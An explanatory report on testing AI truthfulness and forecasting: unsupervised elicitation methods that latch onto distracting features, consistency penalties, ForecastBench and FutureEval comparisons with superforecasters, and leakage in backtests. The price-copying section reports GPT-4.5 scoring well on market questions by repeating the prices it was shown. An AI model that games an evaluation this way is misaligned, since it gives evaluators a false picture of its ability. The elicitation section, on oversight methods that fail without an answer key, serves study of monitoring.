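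The study tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The methods without labels included CCS, principal component analysis and bootstrapped prompting, in which a model repeatedly labels examples, guided by its own previous labels. The study used bootstrapped prompting instead of ICM because it takes much less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy, so the results are indirect evidence about ICM. Easy-to-hard methods train a probe on a simple task with known answers, in this case comparing the sizes of numbers, and apply it to a harder task.

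The researchers also tried two possible remedies. In one, they combined CCS with training on the easy task. In the other, called ensembling, they added up the scores of many probes, hoping that some tracked the truth.

The researchers added distracting features to pairs of solutions to school maths problems. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when the prompt included a professor's answer that matched one of the two solutions at random. Most lost less than five points when one solution had extra punctuation, and less than two when the grammatical tense was changed. The loss therefore seems to depend on how noticeable the feature is to the model.

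Some distracting features occur in the data without anyone adding them. When the task was to judge whether statements by politicians and others were factually correct, the labels from every method except ensembles of principal components matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When the task was to identify sexually explicit online comments, the labels from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even though the prompt named the feature the methods were supposed to find.

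In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) had proposed addressing such distractions by grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately. Canavan and colleagues found that this method did not appreciably improve accuracy when the prompt included the professor's answer.

To test imbalanced data, the researchers used sequences of ten computer commands that either did a legitimate job or installed malware. A company looking for malicious behaviour would probably have many safe examples and few or no malicious ones, so the training sets were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. The researchers measured how often each method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one; guessing would score 0.5. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method exceeded 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which reached 0.87 with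 the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. On maths problems, imbalance did not always hurt CCS, which did as well or better when all the training solutions were wrong but significantly worse when they were all correct.

The third dataset mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer. A good method would score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low, and opinions somewhere in between. The researchers measured relative confidence as

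½Var(G) / (½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²),

where G is the set of scores for maths, P is the set for politics, and μ_G and μ_P are their means. The result is 50% if the two sets have the same distribution and approaches 100% if the political scores cluster around the average maths score. No method without labels for this dataset reached 60%, although some were good at telling right maths from wrong. The team's summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that bootstrapped prompting came to label all the politically liberal answers correct. Some other methods had mostly learned to tell maths from politics.

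The combined methods and ensembles sometimes helped, but none worked reliably on all the datasets. The researchers could see these failures only because they had the answers. A company using such a method to find lawbreaking that people would miss would not have them. It also could not detect failures by checking the labels for consistency, because the method had selected them for consistency.

### Training against a bettor

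The betting profit that measures incoherence can also serve as a training penalty, as Andrews proposed in *Revealed Rationality*. Dragonevskiy (2026) argues in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that ordinary language-model training leaves inconsistencies that such a penalty could remove. Suppose half the writers in a collection of texts assert a claim and half deny it, and the two groups tend to write in different styles. A model that predicts these texts perfectly might give the claim a 70% chance in one style and 30% in the other. A bettor could then buy a ticket that pays one dollar if the claim is true for 30 cents and sell an identical one for 70 cents, gaining 40 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data of the same kind would not remove the inconsistency, because a model that imitates the writers faithfully has to reproduce it.

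Dragonevskiy fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, on true and false facts. He compared this with the same training plus a penalty for contradictions between a claim and its negation, and between the same claim in two question formats. The penalty equaled the guaranteed profit from these contradictions. A second experiment added a truth anchor, a squared-error penalty on claims whose truth was known. The table shows averages over several runs, and lower profits mean greater consistency.

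| Training | Negation profit | Cross-format profit | Accuracy on new facts | Accuracy on chains of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: facts only | 0.331 | 0.094 | 86.2% | 95.0% |
| Experiment 1: facts and betting penalty | 0.003 | 0.043 | 78.9% | 70.4% |
| Experiment 2: facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2% | 94.0% |
| Experiment 2: facts, betting penalty and truth anchor | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8% | 91.4% |

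Without the anchor, two of the four runs became more consistent but less accurate. Dragonevskiy found two forms of collapse. In one, the model gave every claim a probability of about 50%, which satisfies both rules. In the other, it gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but no longer tracked the facts.

With the anchor, accuracy was close to that of ordinary training. The second experiment also used a weaker betting penalty and kept the best version from each run. A variant with the original penalty strength stayed accurate too, so the weaker penalty was not essential for accuracy. When Dragonevskiy trained with the anchor but no betting penalty, cross-format profit did not improve, so the anchor could not replace the betting penalty. The same settings were less stable on a 7-billion-parameter model, where one of four runs fell to 51% accuracy on facts.

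The anchor is a partial answer key, and it is the only one of the two penalties that brings in knowledge of the world.

### Reconciling forecasts through their reasons

Forecasts eventually get a partial answer key when their questions resolve. Yuan and colleagues, from MIT and the investment firm Bridgewater's AIA Labs, used resolved questions as that key. Their method corrects the output of an existing forecaster, in this case GPT-5.1 with a news search limited to articles published before each question's release.

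For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 writes three kinds of related questions. One is the negation of the original question. Others cover the alternative outcomes, so that exactly one outcome in the set must occur. The rest form a chain in which each event implies the next, such as a candidate winning by at least 5% and by at least 1%. GPT-5.1 forecasts each question separately and gives its reasoning. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then receives the whole cluster, about seven questions on average, with all the probabilities and reasoning, and revises each forecast.

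Yuan and colleagues trained this smaller model to minimise

0.33 × Brier score + 0.33 × inconsistency + 0.34 × squared distance from the original forecasts.

The Brier score covers only the original questions, whose outcomes were known. The other two terms also cover the questions written by Claude. The training questions came from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public datasets. All of them had resolved before March 2026. The test used 1,587 questions that the benchmark released between May and July 2026.

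The revised forecasts improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.1517 to 0.1375. Violations fell by 89% for opposites, 90% for sets of alternatives and 83% for chains. The table compares the method with other approaches and with versions that lack one of its parts. One column combines opposites and alternatives, and negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Violations: opposites and alternatives | Violations: chains |
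|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1, told the rules but not shown the reasoning | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1, shown the reasoning | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
| Full method without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
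| Full method without the inconsistency term | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Full method with ten forecasts of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |

Projection and the untrained model told the rules both removed every contradiction, but one improved accuracy only slightly and the other made it worse. An example from the paper shows why consistency alone offers so little guidance. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Projection changes both to 45%. If the correct probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already correct and projection makes it less accurate.

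The combined squared error still falls in the second case, from 0.04 to 0.025, as the dominance result guarantees. But that guarantee applies only to the related forecasts as a whole. Yuan and colleagues scored only the original question in each cluster, and projection can make that forecast less accurate. The guarantee did not apply to the untrained model, because it could replace the original forecasts with any consistent ones, including ones far from the originals.

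The reasoning helps the smaller model decide which forecast to change. In the election example, one forecast might rest on how the party chooses its candidate and the other on the economy and the polls. The model would have little basis for choosing between 40% and 50% from the numbers alone, but by reading both explanations it can notice that one overlooks important evidence, or combine evidence that neither forecast used in full. Without the reasoning, most of the gain in accuracy disappeared, and the improvement in the Brier score fell to 2.7%, almost the same as for projection. The number and size of the contradictions still fell by about 80%, so making the forecasts agree took little knowledge of the events.

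Without the inconsistency term, the Brier score still improved by 9.7%, and the difference from the full method was well within chance. Replacing the related questions with ten separate forecasts of the same question also made no significant difference to accuracy. Both changes left many more contradictions. Training for consistency therefore made the forecasts more usable together without measurably reducing their accuracy. The gain in accuracy seems to have come mainly from reading the forecaster's reasoning and, to a lesser extent, from training on outcomes. Untrained GPT-5.1 improved the score by 5.8% when given the same reasoning, and the difference from the full method was not statistically significant.

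The method handles only three kinds of logical relation and needs another model to write the related questions. Its training also used outcomes that were known within a year. A developer could apply the trained model to questions that resolve decades from now, but the test results do not show whether its corrections would make those forecasts more accurate.

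## Live forecasting contests: ForecastBench and FutureEval

Only outcomes can show whether a correction makes forecasts more accurate. A live contest collects forecasts before anyone knows the answers, so the answers can't be in any model's training data. Two such contests, ForecastBench and Metaculus's FutureEval, have compared AI systems with skilled human forecasters since 2024. The humans clearly led at first, but by the summer of 2026 neither contest showed a statistically significant difference between them and the best AI systems.

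### From question to score

To run a live test, someone writes questions with rules for resolving them, collects probabilities by a deadline, and later looks up what happened and scores the forecasts. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, automates nearly all of this. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that updates a bank of several thousand questions every night and draws a new set from it every two weeks.

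The program makes dataset questions by filling in templates with figures from regularly updated sources, such as stock prices, economic statistics and counts of protests. It takes market questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger give examples from September 2025. One dataset question asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the 400-metre medley world record a month later, and one market question asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. Forecasters may have to give up to eight forecasts for a dataset question, for dates between a week and ten years away, but only one for a market question.

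AI teams receive the questions 24 hours before the deadline. The original sets had 1,000 questions, which were impractical to answer by hand. Since 2025 the sets have had 500, half of each type. Each market question comes with the market's probability from ten days before the deadline, when the program built the set. On a prediction market, this probability is the price in dollars of a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens.

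When a resolution date arrives, the program looks up the figure in the dataset or the platform's official resolution. Some market questions stay open for years, so the 2025 paper scored forecasts on open questions against the crowd's latest forecast, because crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as the resolution date nears. This produced scores sooner, but until a question resolved, the scores measured agreement with other forecasters instead of accuracy.

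### The 2024 human comparison

In July 2024, the institute asked 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments, to forecast 200 of the questions. Each person got 20 of them. Members of the public spent an hour on theirs, while the superforecasters had nine days. About halfway through, the superforecasters moved to a group stage, where they could see and discuss one another's forecasts and answer more questions. Karger and colleagues used each group's median forecast. The table shows Brier scores, where lower is better.

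| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| General public | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown market prices and current data | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not shown them | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

The superforecasters' lead over both the public and the best model was statistically significant. The overall score weights dataset and market questions equally, although there were 422 dataset forecasts and only 76 market forecasts. The best model did better than the public on dataset questions but worse on market questions, even though it could see the market prices.

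Half of the 1,000 questions for AI systems combined two events and asked for the probability of each combination, such as both happening or only the first. The human forecasters did not answer these, so Karger and colleagues estimated their scores by treating the two events as independent and multiplying the probabilities, which probably understates human ability. Even so, the superforecasters' estimated score was better, at 0.076 against 0.130 for the best model. AI systems' weaknesses on related questions may have lasted longer than their general gap with superforecasters. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that the institute's own test about a year earlier had found AI systems significantly worse on conditional questions. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 still thought that top superforecasters were better at them.

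### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

A model released in 2026 answers different questions from the ones the superforecasters answered in 2024, so raw Brier scores would favor whoever got the easier set. The institute therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's score on that question.

For market questions on the main leaderboard, a question's difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) worked through the calculation using the benchmark's published code and data. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. The superforecasters' average Brier score on them was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so subtracting the market's score gave them an adjusted score of −0.0173. A forecaster with a better raw score of 0.05 would have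 a worse adjusted score, +0.02, if the market had scored 0.03 on that forecaster's questions.

Dataset questions have no market, so the institute uses a two-way fixed effects model. In its basic form, this treats each score as

score of forecaster i on question j = aᵢ + dⱼ + error,

where aᵢ measures how badly the forecaster does in general and dⱼ how hard the question is. The program can estimate both because many forecasters answer each question and many of them take part in several rounds. Suppose an older model trailed the superforecasters by 0.03 on the 2024 questions, and a newer model beat the older one by 0.02 on later questions. The estimated gap between the newer model and the superforecasters is then 0.01, although they have no question in common. This assumes that the older model forecasts equally well in both periods. Its knowledge goes out of date, however, so the institute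 stops using a model to estimate difficulty more than a year after its training data ends.

In the institute's simulations, rankings by the adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true rankings, compared with 0.64 for the ordinary Brier score. But subtracting the market's error does not fully correct for question difficulty. Dominus found that when the market's error rose by one unit, the average forecaster's rose by only about two-thirds of a unit, so harder questions made forecasters look better relative to the market. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their score only slightly, from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

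Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

Perfect forecasts score 100%, and answering 50% every time scores 50%. The index rewards honest forecasts approximately as the Brier score does, although Kučinskas and colleagues state that the two are equivalent in this respect. For a single question, the index is the probability given to what happened, which gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. This incentive becomes negligible over hundreds of questions.

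### From a clear lead to likely parity

In October 2025, the superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The general public had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and estimated that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In March 2026, the superforecasters led 70.6% to 67.9% on the new index, and the estimate moved to May 2027.

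Parity came sooner than either estimate, though within both intervals. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. A test comparing its accuracy with the superforecasters' gave a p-value of 0.41, which is almost no evidence of a difference. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16.

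Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system from a named team had done before. AI had already caught up on dataset questions in May, but the institute considered the market result more significant because market questions more often require judgment about one-off events.

A high p-value does not show that two forecasters are equally good, since a test with too little data would also produce one. The institute cautioned that the most recent superforecaster forecasts dated from 2024, that the statistical link to them becomes less reliable over time, and that scores could shift as more questions resolved. The confidence intervals for many systems overlapped substantially with the superforecasters', which is more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

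The institute planned to repeat the comparison with superforecasters in fall 2026. No results seem to have appeared by early December. Alexander, writing on 19 November after talking to people at the institute, still relied on the July findings.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from a single exercise two years earlier, in which the superforecasters worked "largely alone, with minimal updating". This understates the discussion stage that Karger and colleagues described, but the exercise was still smaller than the company's normal practice. The 2024 questions had about eight forecasts each, while the company reports in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that it usually assigns at least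 16 superforecasters to a question and lets them update as news arrives.

The 2024 score is a fair standard for what a few skilled people can do in nine days. A larger team with more time might well have done better, so the score probably understates the best that people can do. It is also unclear how today's superforecasters would compare, since they can use AI themselves.

Good Judgment also objects to the questions. AI systems can look up long data series and calculate how often something has happened, which helps on dataset questions. Developers have also had two years to study the templates. Some market questions also favor this approach, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. The company's clients more often ask about new geopolitical situations with little data. AI still matched the superforecasters on this set of questions, but the objection limits how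 far that finding extends.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports a third objection, from a superforecaster whom the institute had surveyed. This person pointed out that with enough AI entries, one would eventually pass the human score by chance. ForecastBench had tested more than 500 entries by August 2026. The best of many similar forecasters will usually have been lucky as well as good, so it will tend to do worse on new questions. Something like this happened on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions and ranks systems after about ten days. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March, and only one of them still did in April. Luck is a weaker explanation for July, when 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters, although some came from the same team and probably made similar errors.

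### Copying the market price

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's probability, so an AI system can repeat it. GPT-4.5 did this in 2025. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market probabilities it had seen and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Because prediction markets are fairly accurate, this gave GPT-4.5 the best market score of any model at the time.

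The difficulty adjustment determines exactly what copying is worth. A system that submitted the market price from the due date would make the same errors as the market, so its adjusted score would be zero. The price in the question set is ten days older and slightly less accurate, by 0.0076 Brier points in Dominus's calculation. The leaderboard adds the average difficulty of the market questions, 0.0769 in August 2026, to each adjusted score before converting it. Copying the older price therefore gives an index of

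(1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) × 100% ≈ 70.9%.

The table compares this with other scores on market questions in August 2026. The institute runs its own simple models with and without the price, and the table gives their median results.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Cassi | 76.6% |
| Superforecasters | 75.6% |
| A copy of the price on the due date | 72.3% |
| A copy of the price in the question set | 70.9% |
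| The institute's models, shown the price | 68.1% |
| The institute's models, not shown the price | 51.5% |

The institute's models did little better than always forecasting 50% when they weren't shown the market price. Seeing the price improved their scores by about 16 points, but they would have done even better by copying it. Three-quarters of the systems on the leaderboard scored no better than they would have by copying the price they were shown. A system with a respectable score on market questions may therefore have used hardly any judgment of its own.

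Cassi scored above both copying lines, so copying alone cannot account for its score. The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. Cassi and the superforecasters may both have started from the price and improved on it. That is a real skill, but it requires a market, and few judgments without an answer key have one.

Dominus also tested how many of 527 entries differed reliably from the market. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were reliably worse and none were reliably better. Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price the forecasters were shown, but the calculation uses the more recent price from the due date, which is harder to beat. Without the correction, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) beat the market. Dominus argues that the uncorrected results are fair to use for both because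 other people had singled them out beforehand. This argument works for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but is weaker for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it had come top on largely the same questions.

The published index can also change when the forecasts haven't, so only scores from the same date are comparable. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3% in April to 75.6% in August because the resolved market questions had become harder on average, which raised the amount the leaderboard adds.

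### FutureEval

In its July reply, Good Judgment also said that professional forecasters had led AI in every Metaculus contest "by a large margin". That was not true of the spring contest.

Metaculus's series, now called FutureEval, avoids some of ForecastBench's difficulties. Ten professionals answer the same questions in the same season as the AI systems, which Metaculus calls bots, so the comparison needs no adjustment for difficulty and no old human scores. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots cannot copy them, but a bot could still consult a public market on the same event. The series also includes questions that need more than a yes or no, such as one in spring 2026 about how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

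That season, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, and the professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using only the questions that the professionals had not answered, so luck on the shared questions could not get a bot onto the team. It then combined each team's forecasts, taking the median for yes-or-no questions and averaging the distributions for numeric ones. A head-to-head score of zero means the two teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

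| Season | Bot team's average score per question | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not significantly different from 0 (p = 0.935) |

For the first year the bots made no visible progress against the professionals, although the models behind them improved. Most of the gap closed between mid-2025 and spring 2026. In summer 2026 the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published on 1 December. Chance could produce a much larger lead, and the bots' improvement since spring was not significant either. About a hundred questions are too few to detect a small difference between teams. The spring interval, for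 instance, runs from a lead of more than two points for the bots to a lead of almost five for the professionals.

In the spring contest, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins when they won. The bots were ahead on questions with numerical answers and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

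Ranked individually, people still held most of the top places. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot in spring, and four did so in summer. Combining forecasts helped the bots. The best single bot scored −4.51 against the professional team in spring, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding many weaker bots lowered the score, and the team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. Parity in FutureEval therefore means parity between two small, selected teams, and a user who consults one bot gets a less accurate forecast.

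Other evidence supports the same conclusion. In 2025, de Neufville argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind in August 2026, when bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). He works with a company that makes one of these systems.

### Questions that AI writes and resolves

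Both contests need a steady supply of questions, and good ones take time to write. ForecastBench saves effort by using templates and existing platforms, which limits the questions it can include. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents for every step, from finding a topic to establishing the outcome.

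They began with 2,500 short texts, mostly news articles. An agent with web access read each text and proposed up to seven rough questions, and another agent wrote a precise rule for resolving each question, which produced 14,073 questions. Separate agents then checked whether each question rewarded research and judgment, whether its wording was unambiguous and whether another agent could resolve it. A question had to get the highest rating on all three, and removing duplicates left 1,499. These included whether New Zealand would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of 2025 and whether coal would supply at least 16% of US electricity that October.

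In January 2026, three agents running Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer. They disagreed on 131 questions, and for those an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 also gave an answer. To check the results, an experienced forecaster resolved a random sample of 100 questions by hand, which took 13 minutes per question on average. At that rate, the full set would have taken about 325 hours.

The forecaster found that three of the 100 questions should have been annulled because the specified sources had not published the necessary data. The agents had annulled only one of these. They had also given the wrong answer to two other questions, one in each direction, for a total of four errors. Bosse and colleagues estimated the underlying rates by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the sample, a standard way to avoid overconfidence:

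questions needing annulment = (3 + 1)/(100 + 2) ≈ 3.9%,

wrong resolutions = (4 + 1)/(100 + 2) ≈ 4.9%.

The headline figures are therefore about 96% sound questions and 95% correct resolutions. The 95% intervals are wide, from 1.1% to 8.4% for annulments and from 1.6% to 9.8% for resolution errors. Metaculus's annulment rate of about 8% falls within the first interval, although Bosse and colleagues compare their rate favourably with it. When other expert forecasters rated 149 of the questions, they rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and called another 17% trivial or uninteresting.

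The questions separated stronger models from weaker ones. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 0.149 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179. Gemini 3 Pro's result was a backtest, because the model came out after the research for the forecasts was complete and worked from GPT-5's stored research under a pretended date.

### What wrong resolutions do to scores

Suppose a forecaster gives probability c to what really happens. The correct Brier score is (1 − c)². If the resolver records the opposite outcome, the score becomes c², so the error adds

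c² − (1 − c)² = 2c − 1.

If a question is resolved wrongly, a forecaster who gave the true outcome 90% scores 0.81 instead of 0.01. One who gave it 60% scores 0.36 instead of 0.16, and one who gave it 50% gets the same score either way. Wrong resolutions therefore penalize good, confident forecasters the most. If 2% of outcomes are reversed at random, as in the hand-checked sample, a forecaster who gives the true outcome 80% on average loses 0.012 points, and one who gives it 70% loses 0.008. The gap between them shrinks by 0.004, which is small compared with the 0.015 gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.

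Random errors in resolving questions matter more when forecasters are very accurate. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true outcome 100% and another always gives it 95%. If the resolver reverses one outcome in 20, their average Brier scores are 0.05 and 0.0475, and the less accurate forecaster wins because lower scores are better. Forecasters then do best by predicting what the resolver will record, which means never giving 0% or 100%.

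Resolvers' errors can be systematic. Bosse and colleagues found that agents struggled to establish that something obscure had not happened, because finding no report proves little. For example, the Gemini agents incorrectly resolved a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organisations linked to Venezuela to its sanctions list. Answering it required searching an official database. A resolver that treats missing reports as a "no" gives undeserved credit to forecasters who lean towards "no" on obscure events, and adding more questions of the same kind does not remove this bias.

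Several agents can also make the same mistake, so a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it looks. In this study, Gemini 3 Pro was both the best forecaster and the main resolver. If it misread a question the same way in both roles, the error would have counted as a successful forecast. About two in every hundred outcomes were reversed, so these errors could explain its whole lead over GPT-5 only if almost all of them favoured it. They could, however, account for part of a smaller lead.

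## Backtests on events that have already happened

A developer who tests a change to a forecasting system in a live contest may wait months to learn whether the change helped. In a backtest, the system forecasts past events as if from an earlier date, so the developer gets the result the same day. This seems fair because a language model's training data ends at a knowledge cutoff, so a model with a January cutoff should have no information about what happened in March.

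A backtest is valid only if the forecaster sees no information from after the pretended date. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, showed how often later information leaks through. Two of them had also worked on the 2024 consistency checks, and the paper includes that study's dataset among the faulty ones it describes.

### Questions that give away their answers

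Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A researcher building a backtest in 2025 includes the question because it resolved when she died in 2022. A forecaster that knows the test takes place in 2025 can answer "no" without knowing anything about her health, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and nobody could have confirmed a "yes" before then. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage. It can also give away a "yes". If a time traveller from 2035 already knows whether people will find alien life before 2040, the answer must be "yes", because nobody could confirm a "no" until 2040.

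At least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, including one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In PROPHET, which Zhengwei Tao and colleagues released in 2025, the share was at least 10%. A share of 10% is enough to affect a ranking, because a forecaster with a Brier score of 0.20 would improve to 0.18 if it recognised these questions and answered them correctly with certainty.

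Researchers can close this leak by keeping only questions that would be settled by the day of the test, whatever the answer. This leaves fewer questions and excludes those with distant deadlines.

### Questions written from the news

Researchers can get more questions by having a language model turn recent news articles into questions that someone could have asked beforehand. But newspapers mostly report things that happened. One question in a dataset by Dai and colleagues asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. A sensible forecaster would have put the chance near zero, but someone who knew the questions came from news articles would have guessed the correct answer, "yes". Paleka and colleagues judged that over 90% of the dataset was too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, though they call this estimate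 subjective.

They also trained a small 2021 language model on the dataset's earlier questions and tested it on later ones, without giving it any news. It got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right, where always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, the same method got only 55% and 59%, so the small model had probably learned how the dataset's questions were written rather than how to forecast.

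Writing questions from later news articles also leaves some questions out. In 2024, a forecaster could reasonably have been asked about a company's revenue in the third quarter of 2025. If the company closed early in 2025, the answer is zero, but few later articles would prompt anyone to write the question. Some researchers add altered versions of each question that have the opposite answer, as the 2024 consistency study did. This balances the answers, but the questions remain too specific.

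### What a dated search returns

Most forecasting systems search the web, and researchers often rely on the search engine's date filter to hide later pages in backtests. The filter uses the date attached to a page, which may be wrong or stay the same when someone updates the text. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January to September of that year. One result was dated 14 January but highlighted the prize, which was not announced until October.

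Pages that really are old can leak information too, because a present-day search engine selects and ranks them. A search for "jan 6" limited to dates before 2020 returned an article on how the Electoral College works, though few people would have connected that subject with the date before the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Paleka and colleagues strongly suspect that later events shaped these rankings, but they could not prove it.

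*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often date-filtered searches return information from after the cutoff date, using about 390 resolved questions from Metaculus. The researchers collected roughly 100 pages per question and had a language model grade each page for such information. With Google's date filter, at least one page contained a major clue for 71% of the questions and the answer itself for 41%. With DuckDuckGo's filter, the figures were 81% and 55%.

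One question asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. A 2016 article contained nothing recent, but a list of related stories on its page mentioned a launch in December 2023. Missing information can also be a clue. For a question about whether the US and Iran would go to war by 2024, the filtered search returned a timeline of their conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war.

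On 93 questions for which Google had returned the answer, the model GPT-OSS-120B had a Brier score of 0.242 when it read only pages without later information, and 0.108 when it read pages with major leaks. Without any pages it scored 0.244, so the clean pages hardly helped.

In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) compared live searches with later ones. In September 2026 they recorded what commercial search services returned for open prediction-market questions. After the questions had settled, they repeated some of the searches for 60 of the questions, using each service's date filter. Gemini 3.8 Flash then made forecasts from the results.

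| Search results | Questions whose answer the results all but stated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded while questions were open | 10% | 0.224 |
| Serper, searched later with date filter | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, searched later with date filter | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, searched later with date filter | 92% | 0.080 |

The 10% for the live results comes mostly from facts that were already public and from false alarms by the model that graded the pages. Exa's filter removed every page with a later date but let through pages with no date, which made up 61% of its results. Market prices scored 0.176 on the full set of 144 settled questions. Two of the date-filtered searches made the model look much better than the market, although it did worse than the market on live evidence.

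### What the model already knows

Developers publish a knowledge cutoff to tell users when a model's answers may be out of date. The model may still have seen later information. For example, the cutoff may cover only the main training data and not the user feedback a developer collects afterwards.

A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 had a stated training cutoff of October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues asked it when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, its answer identified no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered 15 November, in San Francisco. This suggests that its training data included events after the stated cutoff, but it is not conclusive, because the press had already discussed a possible meeting by October and the model could have guessed the date.

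A safer rule is to use only events that happened after the model's release, or at least a few months after its stated cutoff. Even then, researchers have to check the standing instructions that a developer adds to a finished product for later information. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

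Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not work well. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023. They compared the models' performance on questions that had resolved before every model's cutoff with their performance on questions that resolved after all the cutoffs. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done about equally well on both sets, but 52% of the original gap in performance remained.

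The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also looked at questions from the last quarter of 2024. These resolved after GPT-5.1's cutoff but mostly before DeepSeek-V3.2's. DeepSeek had a Brier score of 0.136 on them, and GPT-5.1 had 0.204. GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that neither model could have known about, so DeepSeek's advantage on the 2024 questions probably came from its later training data.

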